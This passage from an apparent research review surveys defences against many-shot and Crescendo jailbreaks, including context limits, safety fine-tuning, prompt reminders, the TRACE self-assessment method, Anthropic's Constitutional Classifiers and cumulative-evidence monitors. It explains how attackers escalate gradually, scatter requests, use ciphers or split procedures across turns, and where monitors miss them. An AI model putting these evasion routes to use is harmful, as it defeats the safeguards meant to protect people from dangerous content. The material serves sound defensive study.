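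Copying rules forward does not preserve safety information that nobody marked as a rule. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions suicidal intent early in a long conversation. If the software then drops that message, the model may be unable to recognise the danger in a later one.

A monitor has the same problem if it reads only the shortened history. The early questions in a Crescendo attack may be the best evidence of where the conversation is heading, and a summary can reduce them to a harmless-looking topic. But the provider receives every message before it is summarised, so it can save the originals for the monitor even when the model no longer reads them.

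### The cost to legitimate users

An 8,000-token window holds about 4,800 to 6,400 English words. The documents and requests in *LongSafety* averaged 5,424 words, so many would barely fit or not fit at all, even though the documents are ordinary web documents rather than books or large codebases.

Agents would fare worse with a short context window. One group of tasks in *CompAct-Bench* uses a system prompt of roughly 30,000 characters, or about 7,500 tokens at four characters each. An 8,000-token window would leave about 500 tokens for the task, the tool outputs and the answer. Shorter windows would also prevent users from giving a model many harmless examples, which improved Claude 2.0's performance on ordinary tasks.

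Users would accept a cap of 200,000 tokens much more easily, and it might take little useful capability away from some models. In tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, two of the four models already did much worse on harmless agent tasks at that length. But 200,000 tokens still leave room for about 775 shots of average length, three times the largest number Anil and colleagues tested.

Turn caps have a similar problem. Bing's five-turn cap was enough for most people looking something up, but users were still unhappy with it. Someone revising a report or fixing a program with an assistant may need dozens of turns, while Crescendo often needs only two or three.

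Limits can still be useful in narrower applications. An application that answers short customer questions doesn't need a million-token input, and its developer can reject long inputs with almost no effect on users. The provider of a general-purpose API can't set such a tight limit without turning away customers who chose it to process long documents or run agents.

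## Training the model and changing the prompt

A provider that wants to keep a million-token context window has to make the model less responsive to bad examples or change the prompt before the model reads it. For many-shot jailbreaking, researchers test such a defence by checking whether it raises the intercept of the power law or flattens its slope. Crescendo has no shots to count, so they compare its success rates with and without the defence.

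### Safety training on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues first tested whether more of the usual safety training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, would solve the problem. They measured the power law at several points during training. As training continued, harmful answers became less probable in prompts with no examples, so the intercept rose. But the slope did not flatten, and adding examples still made harmful answers more probable.

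They then trained models on the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to ten shots, and tested the trained models on prompts of up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts, also of up to ten shots. A second model scored the replies and penalised harmful ones. Both methods raised the intercept but barely changed the slope or the floor *K*.

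After enough supervised fine-tuning, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made harmless answers more probable, because the model had already learned to give them. Harmful examples still made harmful answers more probable. The training had improved the model's default behavior without stopping it from learning harmful behavior from the prompt, which fits the Bayesian account of safety training as a change in the starting weights.

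These results come from 2023 models and from training prompts of at most ten shots. Anil and colleagues leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could do better.

### How many shots a higher intercept adds

When *K* is zero, as noted earlier, bringing the NLL down to the level *L* at which the attack starts to work takes *n* = (*C*/*L*)^(1/*α*) shots. If training raises *C* to *C*′ and leaves *α* alone, the number becomes *n*′ = (*C*′/*L*)^(1/*α*). Dividing the second expression by the first gives

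*n*′/*n* = (*C*′/*C*)^(1/*α*)

*L* cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on exactly where the attack starts to work. The table applies the formula to an attack that needed 128 shots before training doubled *C*. The values of *α* are illustrative, and each shot takes 258 tokens, as in the earlier estimate.

| *α* | Shots needed after *C* doubles | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 512 | 132,000 |
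| 0.3 | about 1,290 | 333,000 |
| 0.2 | 4,096 | 1,057,000 |
| 0.1 | about 131,000 | 34 million |

At an *α* of 0.3, doubling *C* makes the attack ten times as long, but it still takes up only a third of a million-token window. *C* would have to rise about 2.8-fold to make the attack too long to fit. At an *α* of 0.2 or below, doubling *C* is enough. Whether a higher intercept protects a model therefore depends on how steep its slope already is, and in the Claude 2.0 family the larger models had steeper slopes.

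Flattening the slope has a larger effect. If *C* and *L* stay the same, halving *α* squares the number of shots needed, from 128 to 16,384, or about 4.2 million tokens.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery report in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning can change the slope after all. They combined two defences on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024.

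The first defence was to strip the special tokens that mark speakers' roles from anything a user sends, so that an attacker has to invent labels for the speakers in the fictitious dialogue. The second was to fine-tune the model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of these prompts used the real speaker tokens and half invented labels. The other examples were ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, which were included to preserve in-context learning.

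The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. The prompts had 48 shots each, except those in the third set, which had 28.

| Task | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insulting the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

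Cleaning the prompt was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. Its success on the harmful requests may not carry over to stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because Llama 3.1 8B was too weak to make sense of the invented labels, and changing the labels had not weakened the attack at all on Claude 2.0.

With both defences in place, the slope disappeared on three of the four tasks. On the first set of harmful requests, it flattened but did not reach zero. The researchers project from the remaining slope that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the 8,192-token window they worked with, but about 3% of a million-token window.

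Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the Claude 2.0 results to the invented labels in their training data. Prompt length is another possible cause. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested on 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots of harmful requests and tested on 48. A slope that is flat within the training range may not stay flat on longer prompts. Tests on longer prompts should be possible, since Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of 128,000 tokens.

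The effect on harmless use was small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a new task from examples equally well. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, was 7.73, not significantly different from the original's 7.85. But the judges preferred the original model's replies when they compared replies from ordinary conversations side by side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time. The fine-tuned model had lost some of its explanatory style, but the researchers expect a larger and more varied training set to fix this.

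In the tests, the attacker could adapt only by using invented labels, which the training data also contained. The tests did not combine the attack with another jailbreak.

The researchers also dropped a variant that flattened the slope even more. They had trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful replies as well as the final refusal, hoping to sharpen the distinction between the two speakers. The model did well in behavioural tests, but they judged the risk of teaching it the harmful behaviour too great.

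### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

Changing the prompt requires no training, and a provider can do it for a model whose weights it doesn't control. Anil and colleagues tried two such defences on 205-shot prompts about deception. The first placed examples of refusals before the user's text and cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%. The second placed written warnings about jailbreaks before and after the user's text and cut the rate to 2%. Shorter prompts gave similar results. The researchers did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful.

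Position may explain much of the gap. The refusals came before all 205 harmful examples, while one of the warnings came after them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested position directly with a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example to every prompt. The example is a generic request for help with getting around security checks, followed by a short refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded 63.5% of the time without the example, 58% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the user's request.

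These are the success rates on HarmBench requests with the example at the end. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the replies.

| Model | Many-shot, before | Many-shot, after | Crescendo, before | Crescendo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0% |

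Even without the defence, many-shot jailbreaking worked only about a tenth of the time on the two commercial models, while Crescendo worked about half the time. Whatever protected those models from long runs of harmful examples was much less effective against gradual escalation.

The numbers need independent confirmation. According to the paper, the many-shot results come from 32-shot prompts, but in its separate test of prompt length, the rate for the undefended Qwen model was 22% at 32 shots and reached 39.5% only at 256. SafeEnd also reduced Crescendo and X-Teaming to exactly 0% on all four models and both sets of harmful requests, which is a surprisingly consistent result for one generic refusal.

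With SafeEnd, the success rate stayed at about 4% or lower from 32 to 256 shots on the four models that Chen and colleagues tested at different lengths. That is encouraging, but the NLL can fall steadily while the success rate stays near zero. Chen and colleagues did not fit a power law, so the effect on the slope is unknown.

Their explanation treats the harmful examples as a temporary form of fine-tuning. In two of the models, the internal representation of a fixed harmful request moved towards the region of harmless requests as the number of shots rose from one to 16. They argue that each example has an effect similar to one step of training on it, and that the added refusal pushes the other way:

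Δ*Z* ≈ Δ*Z*_harm + Δ*Z*_safe

Here Δ*Z* is the total shift in the representation of the request, and the two terms are the shifts due to the harmful examples and to the refusal. The equation is an approximation, and it fits the defence's design poorly. In models such as Llama, the representation of each token depends only on the text before it, so a refusal placed after the request can't change how the model represents that request, although it can strongly influence the words that come next. The model may simply be continuing from the most recent example, which would also explain why position matters so much.

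The measured side effects were small. Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its scores on two long-document tests fell by less than half a point. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot prompt.

Chen and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. This is a serious gap because the added example is the same for every user and request, so an attacker who learned of it could plan around it.

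### Reminders during an escalating conversation

Self-Reminder, which surrounds each user message with an instruction to behave responsibly, had mixed results in the original Crescendo experiments. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) added a standing instruction to consider where the whole conversation is heading. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced Crescendo's success rate on 120 harmful goals from 74.2% to 25.8%. X-Teaming's success rate fell less, from 90.8% to 71.7%.

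The reminders also made the model much less useful. It fully answered 93% of harmless prompts on sensitive-sounding topics without them, but only 61% with them. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether their warnings had a similar effect, and this is the closest available evidence. Because the wording and the model were different, it can't establish how their warnings would have affected Claude 2.0's usefulness, but a provider should not assume that a few sentences of caution will leave a model as useful as before.

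Goal Prioritization, which is meant to make a model put safety ahead of helpfulness, was less effective. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it lowered Crescendo's success rate from 77% to 63% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 57% to 52.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They say the method generates five candidate replies and ranks them, which added about 7.5 seconds to a reply. But the paper they cite for it describes training models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, so it is unclear which method they tested.

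### Safety training on whole conversations

If safety training falls short because it consists mostly of single requests, developers can train the model on conversations. X-Guard does this with 20,000 examples of multi-turn attacks and safe replies, mixed with 10,000 general examples. Red-Queen-Guard uses 11,200 pairs of conversations to train the model to prefer the better of two replies.

Miah and colleagues compared these methods with their own on Llama 3.1 8B. They also included STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety before it answers but uses no multi-turn attacks. The attack figures are success rates per goal. The last column is the share of harmless prompts that the model fully answered, averaged over two test sets.

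| Defence | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Average of seven attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 90.8% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 25.8% | 71.7% | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| X-Guard | 28.3% | 58.3% | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 20.8% | 30.8% | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 10.0% | 44.2% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.2% | 20.8% | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Training on attack conversations helped, but not reliably. X-Teaming released X-Guard together with its attack, and the attack still succeeded against X-Guard on more than half of the goals. Red-Queen-Guard did well against Crescendo but failed on 80% of goals against ICON, an attack that hides the request inside a forged document. Crescendo succeeded least often against STAIR, which had seen no multi-turn attacks in training, but STAIR refused nearly half of the harmless prompts.

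Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off with two other methods that train on conversations, MTSA and MUSE. MTSA reduced Crescendo's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 77% to 34.5%, and MUSE reduced it to 31%. With MUSE, the model refused 28% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 9%.

### A written assessment before every reply

TRACE, published in August 2026, trains the model to write a short assessment of the whole conversation before each reply. The user sees only the reply. The assessment has four parts:

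1. The model lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 types. One type is a gradual move from general questions to harmful detail, and another is the splitting of a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.
2. It makes the best case that the user's purpose is innocent and the best case that it is hostile, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
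4. It chooses an action. Scores of 1 and 2 lead to a full answer, 3 to a limited answer, and 4 and 5 to a refusal.

A score of 3 means the conversation is clearly heading toward harm, but the model could still answer the current message harmlessly. The model then replies in general terms and leaves out practical detail. This suits Crescendo, in which the attacker builds each request on the previous reply. The two competing interpretations are meant to keep the model from refusing just because the topic sounds dangerous, or answering just because the wording sounds innocent.

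Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 attack conversations from five automated attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming. They added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an example assessment of the conversation as it stood at each turn. After supervised fine-tuning on these assessments, Crescendo still succeeded on 40.8% of goals. A round of reinforcement learning reduced that to 14.2%.

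The reward in the second round had three components:

reward = 0.3·*R*(risk score) + 0.2·*R*(signs of manipulation) + 0.5·*R*(reply)

In training, the method compares each component with its average over eight attempts at the same turn before adding the components together. A correct risk score earns 1 point. A score one too high loses 0.2 points, a score one too low loses 0.4, and a larger error in either direction loses 1. The reply component penalises refusing a harmless request as heavily as answering it with harmful content. This equal penalty may explain why TRACE refused so few harmless prompts, although the supervised stage alone had already reached 90% compliance.

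The method also worked against two attacks that were not in the training data. The success rate of Foot-in-the-Door fell from 80.8% to 20%, and that of AMA, which approaches a harmful goal through analogies, fell from 48.3% to 19.2%. The same training reduced the average success rate on Qwen3-8B from 77% to 13.8%. STAIR's lead over TRACE against Crescendo is five of the 120 goals.

The evidence on harmless conversations is weaker than the 93.3% in the table suggests, because that figure comes from single prompts. For conversations, Miah and colleagues report how often the model noted at least one sign of manipulation. That share rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh in attacks, and stayed near zero in harmless conversations. The ordinary conversations in their training data avoided sensitive topics, and if the test conversations did too, they were an easy test. A nurse asking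 increasingly specific questions about overdoses or a novelist researching a poisoning would be a harder one.

TRACE had little effect on the model's general ability. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 81.1% to 79.6%, while its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 61.5% to 68.2%. The assessment added about 250 tokens to each turn of a harmless conversation and about 520 to each turn of an attack, and the provider has to pay for them.

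More attempts would probably raise the attack success rates. Crescendo had three conversations per goal, each with up to ten rounds. In a separate test with AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that uses single prompts, the success rate against TRACE on Llama 3.1 8B was 11.7% after three attempts, 21.7% after five and 38.3% after ten. Miah and colleagues also estimate that TRACE multiplies the attacker's average effort per success by 5.2 for Crescendo. This increase comes entirely from the lower success rate, since the attacker spent about as many turns per goal as before.

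None of the seven attacks was many-shot jailbreaking, and none used knowledge of the defence. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the 11 signs could write messages that avoid them, or could try to manipulate the hidden assessment directly. The same model answers the attacker's messages and assesses them, so an attack that sways its answers may also sway its assessment.

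## What a monitor has to read

Unlike TRACE, a monitor that runs separately from the chat model doesn't have to judge its own conversation, but it can only catch what appears in the text it receives.

### How often a check runs and how much it reads

How often a check runs and how much it reads are separate choices. A monitor can read the full record once, after the conversation has ended, instead of running at every turn. That helps with investigating an account but comes too late to stop a reply.

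A monitor can run often and still read little of the text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, in which a monitor scores the model's reply again after every token. In the paper's sample of 1,000 requests from Claude.ai, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average reply about 600. On an average request, this monitor would therefore run about 600 times without reading any of the input, which is 97% of the text.

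Frequent checks limit how much harmful text reaches the user before the system cuts off the reply. In a test with 10,000 replies to jailbreak prompts, the monitor stopped 117 too late, after they had revealed harmful information. But frequent checks don't help if the harm is unrecognisable in the text the monitor reads.

### Four scopes on one conversation

Suppose a user wants restricted technical detail but never asks for it openly. In the first message, they ask for the general history of a subject. In the second, they pick out one item from the model's answer, and in the third, they ask how people handled that item at the time. In the fourth, they ask the model to expand on "that last part", and the reply contains the restricted detail.

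| What the monitor reads | What it sees in turns 1 to 3 | What it sees in turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Ordinary questions | A request to expand on something unnamed |
| The model's reply | General answers | The restricted detail |
| The message and the reply | Ordinary questions with fitting answers | The restricted detail, and a request to expand |
| The reply and the whole conversation | Questions that narrow towards a restricted subject | The restricted detail, and the route to it |

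A monitor that reads only user messages never has anything to flag. The other three can all catch the fourth reply if the detail is recognisable. Reading the user's message as well helps when the reply is ambiguous, for instance because the user has just asked the model to use a code word.

Before the fourth turn, a monitor can find signs of the attack only by reading the whole conversation, and those signs are weak because a curious student also asks narrower and narrower questions. A provider that blocked such conversations at turn 3 would stop this attack but also many legitimate conversations.

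### Microsoft's filter and its watchdog

Microsoft encountered the problem in the first row of the table when it tried to defend its own products against Crescendo. In a 2024 blog post, *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*, the company says its standard prompt filters could not detect an intent to jailbreak, because no single prompt was a threat and keywords were not enough.

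Microsoft then changed the filters to read the earlier conversation too. It reports that giving this longer text to its existing detectors, without improving them, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo". This suggests that the detectors could already recognise the pattern but had been given too little of the conversation. Microsoft published no success rates from before or after the change and no false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was or how many harmless conversations the new filter flagged.

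*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (November 2026) compares two ways of running a different detector on recorded conversations, on either the current user message or all the user's messages so far. A conversation counts as flagged if the detector flags any turn.

| Input to the detector | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
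|---|---|---|
| Current message | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All user messages so far | 4.2% | 22.0% |

The percentages fit a test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. If so, including the earlier messages reduced the misses from nine to six and the false alarms from 42 to 18. The main benefit was fewer false alarms, because the detector had already caught nearly all the attacks from single messages but had also flagged about half of the harmless conversations. Even with the earlier messages, it flagged more than a fifth of the harmless conversations. The conversations were recorded in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the detector, and the detector never read the model's replies.

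A monitor that receives the earlier turns may still use them poorly. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), ordinary guard models ignore how turns relate in time even when given the full history. Methods that combine scores across turns are meant to address this. Reading the full history also takes more compute as conversations grow.

Microsoft's other addition was an "AI Watchdog", a separate detection system trained on adversarial examples. Microsoft says that its separateness keeps malicious instructions from influencing it. There is good reason to expect some protection, because examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests show the chat model how to continue the conversation, while the watchdog only has to classify it, which the examples don't demonstrate.

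Separation doesn't make the watchdog immune, because it still has to read text that the attacker influenced.

### What an input monitor can notice in a many-shot prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking gives an input monitor much more evidence of an attack than Crescendo does. The prompt contains openly harmful content, is unusually long, and alternates regularly between questions and answers, often with speaker labels that users rarely type.

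Format is poor evidence of a many-shot attack, because changing the speaker labels did not weaken the attack on Claude 2.0. A monitor that relies on format also raises false alarms, because exam papers, interview transcripts and developers' lists of harmless examples have the same regular structure.

The harmful content in a many-shot prompt is harder for an attacker to remove, and it recurs throughout the prompt. A monitor with a short context window could read the prompt in pieces and find harmful examples in almost every piece. Splitting a Crescendo conversation the same way would destroy the evidence, which lies in how the turns relate to each other.

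The monitor must also read the right fields of the request. If an attacker sends the invented dialogue through an API as a list of earlier turns, a check on only the latest user message would cover the final request but miss all the examples.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented monitors in commercial use are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which cover a narrow range of harms, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their constitution is a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is not. For chemistry, the rules permit explanations of household chemicals and forbid help with purifying restricted ones.

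Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model write requests and replies on both sides of the line. They then varied the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them as known types of jailbreak. The training data also included automated attacks, some of them long or spread over several turns. With this material they trained two monitors:

- The input classifier reads the entire input before the model answers. Its training also covered attempts to set up a coded language that would make the reply unintelligible by itself.
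- The output classifier reads only the reply. After each token, it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on nearly all questions in a domain. They had ten forbidden questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a helpful-only model's answer on a list of expected details. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total.

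None of the 113 reports in Sharma and colleagues' study successfully answered all ten questions. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful strategies, and they link its absence to its openly harmful content. Participants also tried escalating gradually over several turns, but the study gives no separate success rate for this. In the most successful reports, participants mainly made the questions look innocent or drew out very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details.

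On a sample of the participants' prompts, the attack success rate per attempt was 14% with the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction, but the sample covered many kinds of attack. It could account for much less of the reduction against Crescendo, where the messages look harmless.

The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict for real use. An improved version, with rules that covered only chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the broader weapons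 rules, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, so covering more kinds of harm can evidently make a monitor much more disruptive.

Anthropic then ran a week-long public challenge against the improved system in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them obtained answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included using ciphers to get past the output classifier and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. Participants had an automated grader, which a real attacker would lack, to check whether an answer was good enough.

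Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because an attack that works on only some questions still reveals a gap. The prototype's results support him. At the half-detail standard, participants submitted four successful answers to the most resistant question and more than 30 to the easiest. Measuring universal jailbreaks makes sense if the fear is that a novice will get help with every step of building a weapon. It is less informative about Crescendo, where an attacker may want only one answer and can tailor the conversation to getting it.

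### Judging replies in context

The next version changed what the monitor reads. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the earlier version. Attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering the parts of a harmful request through harmless text and having the model reassemble them. They could also get past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer so that it contained only harmless-looking words.

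These methods often make the model's answers worse as well. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers were concerned by this gap because it suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then judges the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Despite the name, it reads the reply in the context of the whole conversation, so it has the broadest of the four scopes. To reduce computation, they added a first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a harm score from activations that the chat model already produces.

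The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
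| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing result. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged one query in 2,000 (0.05%). Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals, but the baseline for that figure is the earlier study's rate of 0.38%. Compared with the old system in the table, the drop is about a third.

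The evidence that context made the monitor more robust is weaker. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. At the old system's rate they would have found about four, a difference that could easily be chance. The exchange classifier was also larger than the output classifier it replaced, which may explain some of the improvement, and it protected a different version of Claude. Still, the one attack on it that got answers to all eight questions took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the old system.

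No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Outside experts found some for the two-stage version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The way Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe matters for Crescendo. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange may begin exactly like a harmless one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. They therefore weighted the error at each token *t* by

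*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ/*τ*)

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's harm score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, and *τ* controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With *τ* at 1 and invented scores of −4, −4 and 4, the last position gets 99.9% of the weight. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without penalty.

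For exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines both scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55·*z*(probe) + 0.45·*z*(classifier)

The two make different errors, so together they catch more than either alone. But the training rewards the probe for detecting harm when it appears, with no particular reward for detecting that a conversation is heading toward harm. Such a system would probably act against Crescendo at the last turn rather than the second or third.

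Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. The probe experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues are a reason for caution, because ordinary Crescendo conversations shifted those representations in Llama 3 8B even though they weren't designed to. Anthropic's probe was trained on different data, runs on a much stronger model and is backed by a separate classifier, so it may not share this weakness. The published red-teaming totals combine all types of attack, so they don't show whether it does.

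### Where checking the reply falls short

When every user message is harmless, the model's reply is the best place for a monitor to look for harm, because the attacker needs the harmful content to appear there even if no question mentions it. This applies only to harm that the monitor can recognise in the text.

Whether a response is harmful can depend on the user's purpose. The same sample of a fraudulent email could help a company train its staff or help a criminal deceive them. Reading the rest of the conversation helps a monitor if the user has revealed their purpose, but users can lie about it. Requests about weapons are easier for a monitor to judge, because a provider can decide to withhold certain technical details from everyone, whatever their reasons.

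Misinformation is difficult for another reason. A persuasive article making a false claim may contain no restricted detail, so the monitor has to check the claim against the facts and determine whether the user wanted propaganda or practice for a debate. Russinovich and colleagues call misinformation a significant challenge for content filters, and the two moderation services they used to score replies had no category for it. When they ran Crescendo by hand on the Gemini Pro chat service of the time, the attack worked on all ten tasks and the output filter was triggered by two, a drug recipe and a sex scene. It let through articles with false claims about vaccines and the climate. That filter is several years old, but Anthropic's much newer classifiers don't address misinformation either, because their rules concern weapons.

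Finally, a set of replies can be harmful even when each one is acceptable on its own. If a user collects one component of a dangerous procedure per turn, a monitor that reads each reply separately never sees the whole procedure. A monitor that reads the whole conversation has all the parts, but it must be trained to judge them together. A classifier trained only to judge the newest reply in context could pass every one. A user who spreads the questions over several conversations evades even the broadest of the four scopes.

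## Adding up evidence across turns

A gradual attack may never produce a single message or reply suspicious enough to block. A monitor that takes earlier turns into account can still catch it by recording weaker signs and raising an alarm once they add up. Most of the monitors described here date from 2026. They differ mainly in what they keep from earlier turns. Some keep a running score, some keep a list of facts, and others keep the conversation itself and judge it again each time.

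### A running score

The simplest record is one number. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a statistical method from the 1950s for noticing that a process has changed. At each turn *t*, a classifier estimates the risk *r*ₜ that the model is about to comply with a harmful request. The monitor converts this risk to log-odds, subtracts a baseline *κ* (the average log-odds in harmless conversations) and adds the difference to a running total *G*:

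*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + ln(*r*ₜ/(1 − *r*ₜ)) − *κ*)

The total starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long harmless opening can't offset later suspicious turns. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *A*.

In this invented example, *κ* is −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%, and *A* is 6.

| Turn | Risk score | Evidence added | Running total | Total if a fifth of the old total fades each turn |
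|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 15% | 1.27 | 2.07 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.61 | 3.68 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.90 | 5.58 | 4.41 |
| 5 | 30% | 2.15 | 7.74 | 5.68 |

A single turn would set off the alarm only if its risk score were at least about 95%. None of the five turns scores above 30%, but their combined scores cross the threshold at turn 5.

### What forgetting costs

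In the last column, the monitor discards some of its old evidence at every turn. The total ends at 5.68, and the attack gets through. If a monitor keeps a fraction *λ* of its total and every turn adds *x*, the total levels off at *x*/(1 − *λ*). If the monitor keeps 80%, that limit is 5*x*. An attack that adds less than 1.2 per turn (a risk score below about 14%) then doesn't set off the alarm, however long it continues.

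Forgetting helps because harmless conversations about sensitive subjects also score a little above average. Suppose a nurse asks about overdoses and every question scores 6.3%. Each question adds 0.3 to the total, which levels off at 1.5 with forgetting but reaches 6 at turn 20 without it.

A better baseline can sometimes avoid this trade. If the provider raises *κ* to −2.7 to match harmless medical conversations, the nurse's total stays at zero and the five-turn attack still reaches 6.2. But no baseline or rate of forgetting can separate the nurse from an attacker whose messages also score 6.3% each. Adding up scores only helps if attacks score higher on average than comparable harmless conversations.

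Yan and colleagues cite a proof that CUSUM detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes a sudden switch between two known random processes. An attacker who chooses each message after reading the last reply doesn't behave like that, so the guarantee doesn't apply to jailbreaks.

### Averages and word patterns

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows why averaging the turn scores instead of adding them fails. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is still 0.5 after 20 turns, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Giving later turns more weight doesn't help, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest score.

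Corll's alternative is for proxies, programs that check traffic between an application and a model without calling another language model. It searches each user message for suspicious phrases, such as claims that an administrator has approved something, and computes

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × (share of turns with a match) + bonuses

The bonuses apply to conversations with several kinds of suspicious phrase, rising scores or near-identical retries. Four turns at 0.5 now score 0.95, well over the threshold. But the formula uses the share of matching turns, not their number, so a one-turn conversation with one match also scores 0.95. Harmless turns lower the share, and Corll attributes 15 of the 54 missed attacks to harmless openings.

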